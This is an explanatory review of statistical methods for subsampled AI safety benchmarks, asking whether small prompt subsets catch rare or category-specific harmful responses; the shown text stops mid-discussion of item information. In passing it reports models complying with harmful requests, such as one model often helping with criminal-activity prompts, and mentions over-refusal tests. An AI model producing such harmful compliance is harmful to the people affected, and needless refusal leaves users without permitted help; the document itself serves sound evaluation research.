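# Do subsampled safety evaluations still catch rare and category-specific failures?

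## What is a subsampled safety evaluation, and what is it supposed to catch?

A subsampled safety evaluation tests a language model on a small share of the prompts in a safety benchmark and uses the responses to estimate the result of the full benchmark. A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, many of them requests that a model ought to refuse, with a rule for deciding whether each response is safe. The larger benchmarks contain thousands of prompts, so running only some of them saves time and money. Researchers usually check the selection by how closely it reproduces the full benchmark's scores or its ranking of a group of models. This check does not show whether the selection also catches harmful behaviour that is rare or that occurs in only one category of harm.

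### From prompts to a score

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical large benchmark, run by MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association. The benchmark's official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crimes, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. A program sends every prompt to the chatbot and collects the responses. A group of language models acts as the judge and labels each response as violating the rules or not, and people check a small sample of the labels. The score is the percentage of violating responses. MLCommons converts it into one grade for the whole set and one for each hazard.

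The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. That allows up to 12 violating responses in the whole set, or one when a single hazard is graded on its own. A chatbot with 12 violating responses, all to weapons prompts, would therefore earn "Excellent" overall despite a 1.2% violation rate on weapons.

Each prompt in a benchmark is an item, and each model's response to it counts as safe or unsafe. The harm rate is the share of responses judged unsafe. It means little unless the prompts and scoring rule are stated, because scoring rules differ considerably. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) runs eight benchmarks with the judge that each one prescribes. The judge is a language model for some, a classifier for others, and a simple search for matching strings of text for two. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024),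 a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, gives 0 for helping with a risky request, 1 for refusing and 0.5 for an ambiguous answer. Its headline figure counts only the 1s, so an ambiguous answer lowers it as much as a harmful one.

Judges also make mistakes. MLCommons designed its judge to let few violating responses pass as safe, and as a result it has a high rate of false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues regard judge error as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. It matters most when harm rates are low. If a chatbot fails on 12 of 12,000 prompts, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% adds about 24 false failures to the 12 real ones.

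A benchmark's harm rate also depends on which prompts its builders chose, so a rate of 1% does not mean that one user request in a hundred goes wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. It recommends calling such results "observed frequency" instead of "probability". Even a full run can find only failures that someone thought to write a prompt for, and 81% of the reviewed benchmarks covered only risks that researchers already knew about.

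### Why evaluators run only part of a benchmark

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) estimates that a full run of modern safety suites takes on the order of 100,000 responses. The six benchmarks in the study contain 19,902 items in total, so testing five models on all of them takes about that many responses.

The cost per response varies widely, though. The same researchers ran 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks in one day for roughly $100, collecting about 370,000 answers. Open-ended responses cost more than multiple-choice answers because they are longer and a judge model or a person has to grade each one.

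Developers also re-test a model as its training data and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) change, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*. Asking each prompt several times multiplies the number of responses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) generated 70,080 responses from 876 prompts and four small models. The case for subsets seems to rest more on the number of runs people want to make than on the price of one run.

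### What counts as a good subset

In a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, give the task a common form. A full evaluation obtains an outcome for every item and combines the outcomes into a result, θ_full, which may be a score or a ranking. A shortened evaluation obtains outcomes only for a subset and estimates the full result from them; call the estimate θ_comp. The aim is

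L(θ_comp, θ_full) ≤ ε, while C_comp < C_full

where L measures the difference between the two results, ε is the error that the evaluator will tolerate, and C is cost. In the simplest case the subset is a random draw and the estimate is its average. The target is always the full benchmark's result, in whatever form the evaluator has chosen. If that form is one overall score, nothing in the formula depends on which prompts the model failed.

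Many methods choose their subset using a response matrix, a table of earlier models' results with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. For AIR-Bench 2024, Spagliardi and colleagues had 82 rows and 5,694 columns. The average of a row is that model's safety score, and one minus the average is its harm rate. The average of a column is the share of models that handled the item safely. Items on which every model had the same result don't help distinguish those models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them before fitting their statistical model. Removing these and the unanswered items reduced their pool from 5,255 items to 5,067.

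To compare a subset's ranking of models with the full benchmark's, researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation. Number the models from safest to least safe, once by the full benchmark and once by the subset. For each model take the difference d between its two ranks. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The coefficient ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose there are five models and the subset's ranking swaps the third and fourth. Two of the rank differences then have size 1 and the rest are 0, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. An alternative is Kendall's coefficient, which is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. In this example it is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

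A high ρ allows more disorder than it may seem to. Spagliardi and colleagues use 0.90 as their threshold and compute ρ on ten models at a time, averaging over many random splits. With ten models, a subset could swap first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list, and still score 0.94. If it only dropped the safest model to fourth place, it would score 0.93. When models tie, which is likely if many score near the top, researchers give them the average of their ranks and compute an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

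### Order, rate and discovery

People want different things from a short evaluation. A developer choosing between two checkpoints only needs to know which is safer, so rank correlation is a sensible check.

An auditor deciding whether a chatbot meets a limit, such as a 0.1% harm rate, needs to know that chatbot's own rate. A ranking of models is little help, because the safest of ten may still exceed the limit. The natural way to check a subsampled evaluation for this purpose is to measure the error in its estimated score.

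Someone who has to repair a model, or decide whether its answers about weapons are safe enough for release, needs to know whether a particular failure exists. One unsafe response shows that it does, provided the judge was right, but a run of safe responses doesn't rule it out, because the model could still fail on prompts that nobody ran.

Research on shortened safety benchmarks has concentrated on whether they preserve model rankings and scores. Spagliardi and colleagues measure their subsets by rank correlation, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly use the error in the estimated score and also report rank correlation. Liu and colleagues, who study benchmarks of abilities such as reading and mathematics rather than safety, add a criterion they call diagnostic fidelity. It measures whether the shortened benchmark shows the same strong and weak areas in a model as the full one. This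 is similar to discovering failures but not quite the same, since a model's weakest category may contain hardly any failures, and a category with a good average may contain one dangerous response.

### What "rare" can mean

A failure may be rare because few prompts trigger it. The model's row in the response matrix then has a few zeros among hundreds or thousands of ones, and each zero would recur if the evaluator repeated the prompt.

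A failure may also be rare because the model fails only occasionally on the same prompt. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen gave each of 876 harmful prompts to four models 20 times, at four temperatures, and had a judge label every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. One model refused a request for a copyrighted passage ten times, partly helped seven times and complied three times. Even at temperature zero, where the random choice is switched off, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs, though some of those changes came from the judge's inconsistency rather than the model's. The four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. Unstable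 prompts are still a general problem for benchmarks, because a cell of the response matrix often records a single response, as in the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and another run might have filled it differently.

Finally, a failure can be rare among models, meaning that one model fails where the others do not. In the matrix, this is a zero in a column of ones. Zeng and colleagues found that DBRX Instruct often complied with requests in a category of criminal activity that other models widely refused. Complying was common for DBRX Instruct, which refused only 15% of the benchmark's prompts overall, and was unusual only in comparison with the other models.

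### Failures in a single category

A model has a category-specific failure when it behaves unsafely on one kind of harm but does well on others. The failure can be common within its category. In a benchmark with 20 equally sized categories, a model that fails 60% of the prompts in one category and none in the others has an overall harm rate of 3%.

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models, which have since been replaced. None refused consistently in every category, not even those with the best averages. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked just behind Anthropic's Claude 3 models, refused requests for medical advice more often than requests for legal advice. Most models refused to produce hate speech about age, but many often produced it about occupation or genetic information.

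Whether such a weakness shows up depends on how finely the benchmark divides harm. AIR-Bench 2024 sorts its prompts into 314 narrow categories, grouped into 45 broader ones. Models refuse prompts in the broad "hate speech" category more reliably than those in any other, so the broad figures alone could hide a weakness in one of its narrow categories. But narrow categories contain few prompts, about 18 each when 5,694 prompts are spread over 314 categories. The labels are also imperfect. Ghosh and colleagues note that they assign each unsafe response to its prompt's category, although a prompt about defamation can draw out a response that is dangerous because it helps with a crime.

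### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 prompts in 20 categories of 50. Model A fails one prompt in each of ten categories. Model B also fails ten prompts, all in one category. The judge makes no mistakes, and each model always responds to a given prompt in the same way.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prompts | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
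| Overall score | 99% | 99% |
| Categories with a failure | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harm rate in the worst category | 1 of 50 (2%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The evaluator can run only 100 of the 1,000 prompts on each model and does not know where the failures are. The full benchmark ranks A and B equally, with a harm rate of 1% each, so a subset that reproduces the ranking and the harm rates meets the usual standard. Would the same 100 prompts also reveal any of A's ten scattered failures, or show that B responds unsafely to a fifth of the prompts in one category? Does that depend on how the evaluator chooses the 100?

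## How many prompts does it take to see a rare failure?

Suppose that a model responds unsafely to a share p of a large set of prompts, and that an evaluator picks one of them at random. The response is safe with probability 1 − p. If the evaluator picks n prompts independently, the probability that all n responses are safe is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The miss probability is the chance that an evaluation shows no failures even though the model sometimes fails. At a harm rate of 1%, a hundred prompts produce one failure on average, but 37% of the time they produce none.

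The formula also works in reverse. An evaluator who has seen n safe responses and no unsafe ones can ask how high the harm rate might still be. The convention is to find the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and p the 95% upper bound. After 100 clean prompts the bound is about 3%. That doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3%. It means that a model with a higher rate would get through 100 random prompts cleanly less than one time in twenty.

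| Random prompts | Chance of a clean run at a 1% harm rate | Chance of a clean run at a 0.1% harm rate | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 26% |
| 25 | 78% | 98% | 11% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | practically 0 | 5% | 0.1% |

Medical researchers have used the rule for decades to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial had it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to a subgroup, such as one age group, if n counts only the patients in that subgroup. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels, in which the 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence.

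### A hundred prompts out of a thousand

In the running example, models A and B each fail ten of the benchmark's 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator can run 100. The pool is small and nobody runs the same prompt twice, so the formula needs a correction. The first failing prompt is outside the sample with probability 900/1,000. If it is, the second is outside with probability 899/999, and so on through all ten:

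900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

A random sample of 100 prompts would therefore miss every failure about 35% of the time, compared with 37% for an unlimited pool. This difference grows as the evaluator runs a larger share of the pool. To cut the chance of missing every failure to 5%, the evaluator needs about 258 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 299 from an unlimited pool.

The 35% is the same for both models, even though B's failures are all of one kind, because a random draw ignores categories. The evaluator also learns much the same from a hit on either model. The sample will include about five prompts from B's bad category, and on average one of those will fail. The chance of seeing two or more failures is only 26%. A single unsafe response from B looks like one of A's scattered failures and is weak evidence that B fails a fifth of the category. Sampling each category separately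 would guarantee five prompts from the bad category but would not add more.

If the model fails only occasionally on the same prompt, as Larsen observed, the evaluation is more likely to miss the failure. Suppose each of the ten bad prompts draws an unsafe response one time in five, and the evaluator runs every selected prompt once. The miss probability rises from 35% to about 82%.

Reusing the same sample across checkpoints also makes persistent failures easier to miss. If the ten failures persist across five checkpoints and a developer draws a fresh 100 prompts for each, the chance of missing them every time is about 0.5%. That chance stays at 35% if the developer reuses the same 100 prompts.

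After a run of 100 prompts with no failures, as many as about 28 of the other 900 prompts in the benchmark could still fail, at the 95% confidence level. Running those 900 would show how many do, but not how the model handles similar requests outside the benchmark. To draw conclusions about those requests, the evaluator has to treat the benchmark itself as a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does this by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from an unseen "super-population". For safety benchmarks, this is at best an approximation, because builders choose the prompts deliberately.

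### Error bars when nothing goes wrong

Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every benchmark score. For results that are either safe or unsafe, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of safe responses and n is the number of prompts, and the 95% interval is s ± 1.96 standard errors. If every response is safe, s is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width whether the run had ten prompts or ten thousand.

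*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the standard 95% confidence interval on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Coverage is much lower when harm is rare. At a true harm rate of 1%, 37% of runs with 100 prompts produce no harmful responses, and each of those runs gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which excludes the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time.

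Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. After 100 clean prompts, their upper limits are 3.7% and 3.6%, respectively. These are higher than the rule of three's 3% because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, while the rule of three allows 5%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, doesn't help because a clean run contains only safe responses. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against the bootstrap for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

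Most benchmark papers report no interval. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 such papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics, and Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give a score without an interval.

### Comparing two models takes more prompts

An evaluator can show that a model's harm rate is below 1% with 299 prompts if none produces a harmful response, but showing that one model is safer than another takes many more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model with a 1% harm rate to an improved version with half that rate. Detecting the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

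The reason is that both models produce few failures. On 520 prompts, the older model fails 5.2 times on average and the improved one 2.6 times. The difference of 2.6 is smaller than its standard deviation of about 2.8. With 100 separate random prompts for each model, the improved model has fewer failures 47% of the time, the same number 35% of the time, and more failures 18% of the time.

In practice, evaluators usually give both models the same prompts. Miller shows that an analyst can then compare the results prompt by prompt, which removes the variation the models share. Under Miller's formula, this reduces the number of prompts needed from 3,679 to roughly 1,200 if the improved model fails only where the older one did. There is no reduction if their failures don't overlap.

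### How much a clean run should change an evaluator's mind

Kaur's main argument concerns the weight of a clean run as evidence. An evaluator is unsure whether a model has harm rate p or only half of it, a 50% reduction being the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. A clean run is more likely from the safer model. Dividing its probability under the higher rate by its probability under the lower rate gives the likelihood ratio

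Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The evaluator multiplies the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ. If Λ is near 1, the clean run barely changes those odds.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, seeing no failures on any of them gives Λ ≈ 0.07, so an evaluator who began with even odds should give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. If p is 0.1%, the same result gives Λ = 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

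Halving the odds takes about 1.4/p prompts. Kaur concludes from this that if nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, no clean run can halve the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Halving the odds is also a lenient standard. Someone who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a clean run to cut the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts at a 1% harm rate, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

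Kaur also finds that, for deciding which of two harm rates is the true one, a clean run on 520 prompts carries more evidence than a single observed failure when the harm rate is above about 0.13%. At a 1% rate, the worse model should fail about five times, so a single failure is itself evidence for the better model. As Kaur notes, whether the model can produce a particular harmful output at all is a separate question, and on that question one reproduced failure is still stronger evidence than a clean run.

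Kaur then applied the statistics to eight existing evaluation suites. Their statistical power, meaning the chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. Both extremes come from suites that don't try to elicit harm. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist of harmful requests, have a power of 22.6% and 18.7%.

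The suites are better at ruling out a single high harm rate. If a model's harm rate is 1%, an evaluation needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. At a rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites is that large. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

Only the number of prompts was measured for each suite. Kaur assumed the harm rates, based on a few published estimates, and applied the same rates to every suite. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern, which is that suites of this size are adequate for failures at 1% and far too small at 0.01%. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old. It also assumes that the trials are roughly independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter rule counts more responses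 as harmful, which raises p and can move a category back above the boundary.

The argument is weakest for testers who adapt their prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-team campaign that elicits harmful responses from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign finds no harm, that result is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a 0.1% failure rate. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers send, because each prompt depends on earlier responses. Evaluators would need to know both percentages to use this result, but laboratories almost never report how often their methods succeed against a model known to be unsafe.

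Full benchmarks are often too small as well. AILuminate is much larger than any suite in Kaur's audit. But if its 1,000 prompts for a hazard are treated as a sample of a wider class of requests, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate of a chatbot with no violations on them is still 0.3%, three times the limit for the top grade. A subset that perfectly reproduces the full benchmark's result has the same uncertainty. If the chatbot has no violations on a subset of 100 prompts, the bound based on those prompts alone is 3%.

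### Related prompts count for less

All these figures treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But benchmark builders often write prompts in families, by filling in a template or rewording the same request. AIR-Bench 2024, for example, varied its phrasing with stylised dialect versions of its prompts, according to its update, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026). A model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others, so the tenth version adds less information than the first.

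In the extreme case, where a model treats all prompts in a family alike, a hundred prompts from ten families of ten give only as much information as ten independent prompts. At a 1% harm rate, the chance of seeing no failures is then 90% instead of 37%, and the upper bound on the harm rate after seeing none is 26% instead of 3%.

For less extreme cases, survey statisticians use the design effect,

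1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153. Kaur cautions that this is a rough guide for rare events and recommends modelling the families directly.

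Real benchmarks vary widely in ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two capability benchmarks. In GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates, ρ was about 0.74. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time. In SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 code repositories, the typical ρ was only about 0.03. Miller found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

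These studies did not test safety benchmarks, where ρ could lie anywhere in that range. Qiu's results suggest that estimating ρ would take little data. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict, usually within a few per cent, how much grouping would widen the spread for a typical new system.

The design effect matters when the evaluator draws whole families of prompts or wants to generalize to requests outside the benchmark. If the evaluator instead draws individual prompts at random from the whole benchmark, and only wants to know about failures in that benchmark, the 35% in the running example holds however similar the prompts are.

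Several responses to one prompt also form a family. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected three responses for each combination of prompt and model. All three were safe in 81.7% of the combinations. A small number of prompts accounted for most of the failures, and several of those prompts failed all three times. Repeating the same prompts is therefore a poor substitute for testing new ones.

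Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of failing prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful responses matters more to users, but the reported count only narrows it to between 0.24%, if each of the four prompts failed once, and 1.2%, if they failed every time.

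### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose instead that a judge model flags every harmful response but also 1% of the safe ones, and that the true harm rate is 0.1%. Of 10,000 responses, ten are harmful, and the judge flags those ten plus about 100 of the 9,990 safe ones. That is about ten false alarms for every real failure, and the measured harm rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Even a model that never does anything harmful would get at least one flag in 63% of runs with 100 prompts.

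Failures that the judge misses have a smaller effect on the search for rare ones. If the judge overlooks one harmful response in ten, the chance of detecting no failures in 100 prompts at a 1% harm rate rises from 37% to 40%.

Real judges can wrongly flag much more than 1% of safe responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of attack prompts, compares its judge with human experts on 270 responses and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These rates are shares of all 270 responses, equal to ten false alarms and 26 missed harms. The judge's reported precision implies that only about 76 of the responses were safe, so it flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Responses to attacks may be harder to judge than plain refusals, so the rate on an ordinary benchmark could be lower.

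Analysts can correct for known error rates. If the judge flags a share t of harmful responses and a share f of safe ones, the measured rate is f + (t − f) × true rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(t − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate t and f from a set of responses that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. Their method is useful for rare failures because the labelled set can contain a much larger share of harmful responses than the test does, provided that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both.

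The analyst must know f, the share of safe responses that the judge flags, very precisely. Suppose the harm rate is 0.1% and the judge flags five of 500 responses that people have labelled safe. The estimate of f is then 1%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points, so the uncertainty is about nine times the harm rate. Estimating f to within 0.05 points would take about 150,000 labels. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats having people label a random sample of the same size. By their formula, a judge that is right 99% of the time on both safe and harmful responses does better only if the harm rate is above about 1%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the judge would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

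In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a similar correction into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. Their main simulation uses a limit of 25%, and they warn that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare.

For someone looking for failures, a simpler remedy is to read the responses the judge flagged. In the example with 10,000 responses, that means reading about 110 to find the ten real failures. Skipping this step can lead to badly wrong conclusions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines attacks that count as successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

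Adding prompts reduces the random variation in a score but does not change the judge's bias. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in applications including safety, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. The shortfall grows with more data. Judge error also makes comparisons between models less reliable, and Arawjo advises against ever running significance tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people.

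### Why the prompts have to be random

The miss probability and the rule of three apply only when the evaluator chooses prompts at random. If an expert picks 100 prompts by hand, or a program picks the 100 that best separated earlier models, the 35% figure from the running example doesn't apply. The subset is then fixed, so it will catch the failure every time if it includes any of the ten failing prompts and never if it doesn't.

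A subset chosen by a program may well be better than a random one. If the program favours prompts on which the new model is likely to fail, finding no failures on 100 of them is stronger evidence of safety than finding none on 100 random prompts. But if it drops prompts that every earlier model handled safely, and the new model fails only on those, a larger subset chosen by the same rule will still miss the failures. The evaluator can't tell which case applies from the number of prompts alone, so 3/n is not a valid bound in either. An evaluator can favour some prompts and still calculate a bound, but only by giving every prompt a nonzero chance of selection and recording those chances.

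## How do anchor-point, item-response and adaptive methods choose prompts?

Methods for choosing a subset of prompts mostly use the response matrix, the table of earlier models' results on every prompt. Some pick prompts that can stand in for many others, while others pick the prompts that best separate safer models from less safe ones. Both approaches rely on patterns in earlier models' results holding for the next model. Ling and colleagues warn that these methods' advantage over random sampling may shrink when new models differ greatly from old ones.

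Researchers developed these methods for tests of ability, such as multiple-choice exams. On a safety benchmark, a safe response counts as a correct answer.

### Anchor points

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, proposed their method for classification tasks, in which a model picks one of a few labels for a text. They started with at least ten earlier models that had run the whole benchmark, and recorded how much probability each model gave to the right label on each item. If the models that are confident on one item are also the ones that are confident on another, running both adds little. The distance between items i and j is therefore

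d(i, j) = 1 − corr(i, j)

where corr is the correlation of the two items' results across the earlier models. Items with perfectly matching patterns are at distance 0, and unrelated items are at distance 1.

The K-medoids algorithm then divides the benchmark into k clusters and picks one real item, the medoid, from each. It is designed to minimize the total distance between the items and their medoids. The k medoids are the anchor points, and a new model answers only those. Its score is a weighted average, with each anchor point weighted by its cluster's share of the benchmark.

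With 1 to 30 anchor points, this score ranked models better than random sampling did in 29 of 30 settings. The gains levelled off towards 100 anchor points, and random sampling sometimes did better with larger subsets. Vivek and colleagues also found a small group of items on one benchmark that the anchor points represented badly, regardless of the number of anchor points or the random starting point.

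Spagliardi and colleagues had to simplify the method for safety benchmarks because many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities and open-ended responses have no fixed set of labels. They correlated the columns of the response matrix, which contain only ones and zeros. This loses some information about easy items. If ten models all choose the right label with confidence ranging from 60% to 99%, the original method can use that variation to help place the item in a cluster. In the simplified version, the item is a column of ones, and its correlation with any other item is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

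The simplified method can still preserve an unusual failure if an earlier model had it. If only one model failed two prompts, and it was the same model for both, their columns are identical, so their distance is 0 and one anchor point can represent both. If a different single model failed each prompt, the distance is just over 1. The prompts that only one particular earlier model failed can therefore form their own cluster if k is large enough.

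An anchor point represents its cluster well only if the new model responds similarly to every prompt in the cluster. Suppose one anchor point represents the category of 50 prompts in which model B, from the running example, fails ten. Its weight is 50/1,000, or 5%. If it is one of the ten failing prompts, it adds 5 percentage points to B's estimated harm rate, although the true rate is only 1%. If it is one of the other 40, it adds nothing, and the evaluator sees none of the ten failures.

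### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) describes each item by a few numbers instead of a whole column of results. Both safety studies use the two-parameter model, in which the probability of a safe response is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's ability, which on a safety benchmark is its general tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. With a = 2, a model with ability 1 above the difficulty responds safely 88% of the time, and a model 1 below it does so 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item separates the two models much less well.

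A program estimates every a, b and θ together by looking for values that make the observed responses likely. This requires responses from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the stability of their estimates by splitting their 192 models into halves and fitting the item-response model to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured their discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards the middle raised the figure to 68%. Spagliardi and colleagues also used such priors and had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark.

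Once the item parameters are known, the program can estimate a new model's ability from its responses to any selection of items. It finds the θ at which

(0 − θ) + Σ a(x − P) = 0

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and the sum runs over the items that the model has answered. The term (0 − θ) comes from a prior assumption that abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

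In this equation, θ depends on the responses to a given set of prompts only through the sum of a × x. Failing an easy prompt therefore lowers the estimated ability exactly as much as failing a hard prompt with the same discrimination, although the easy failure is far more surprising. Failing a prompt with low discrimination hardly changes the estimate. As *Position* (2025) points out, two models with the same score can receive different abilities if they fail on prompts with different discrimination. For example, if models A and B each fail ten prompts, B is rated less safe if its ten have higher discrimination.

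### tinyBenchmarks

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber et al., 2024) combines IRT with clustering. Its IRT model includes several abilities, so a language model can be strong in one area and weak in another. Each item has an offset and one discrimination value per ability, at most 16 numbers in all. The method clusters the items by these numbers, keeps the item nearest the centre of each cluster, and weights it by cluster size as before.

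Another version clusters the items directly by earlier models' results. On 40 models specialised in areas such as biology or finance, its errors grew considerably, while those of the IRT version rose only slightly.

The fitted model also helps to estimate the full score. For the items that the new model has run, the program uses the real results. For each of the others it fills in the predicted probability P. If the new model responds safely to all of 100 prompts, and the average prediction for the other 900 is 0.99, the estimated safety score is

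(100 + 900 × 0.99)/1,000 = 99.1%

The estimated harm rate is 0.9%, close to the true 1% of models A and B, even though the evaluator has seen no unsafe responses. The nine expected failures are predicted from earlier models' results. They can reasonably count toward an estimated harm rate, but they aren't evidence that this model fails on any particular prompt.

Because the predictions may be biased, Maia Polo and colleagues average this estimate with the weighted score on the selected items. For a random selection, the weight on the observed results is

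λ = bias²/(variance/n + bias²)

where the bias is the typical error of the IRT predictions, the variance is that of a single result, and n is the number of items run. With a bias of 2 percentage points and a variance of 0.01, λ is 0.29 for ten items and 0.8 for a hundred. The estimate relies mostly on earlier models when the test is very short and mostly on the new model's own responses when it is longer.

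Accuracy estimated from 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, was on average within about 2 percentage points of the full result. The researchers expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly.

### How much one response reveals

Clustering spreads the subset over different kinds of items. The alternative is to choose the items that pin down a model's ability most precisely. The usual measure is Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

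I = a²P(1 − P)

The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(total information). The most informative item is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. If a model is almost certain to respond safely, a safe response barely changes the estimate.

| Probability of a safe response | P(1 − P) | Share of the maximum | Items needed to match one item at 0.5 |
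|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 84% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 4% | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.4% | 250 |

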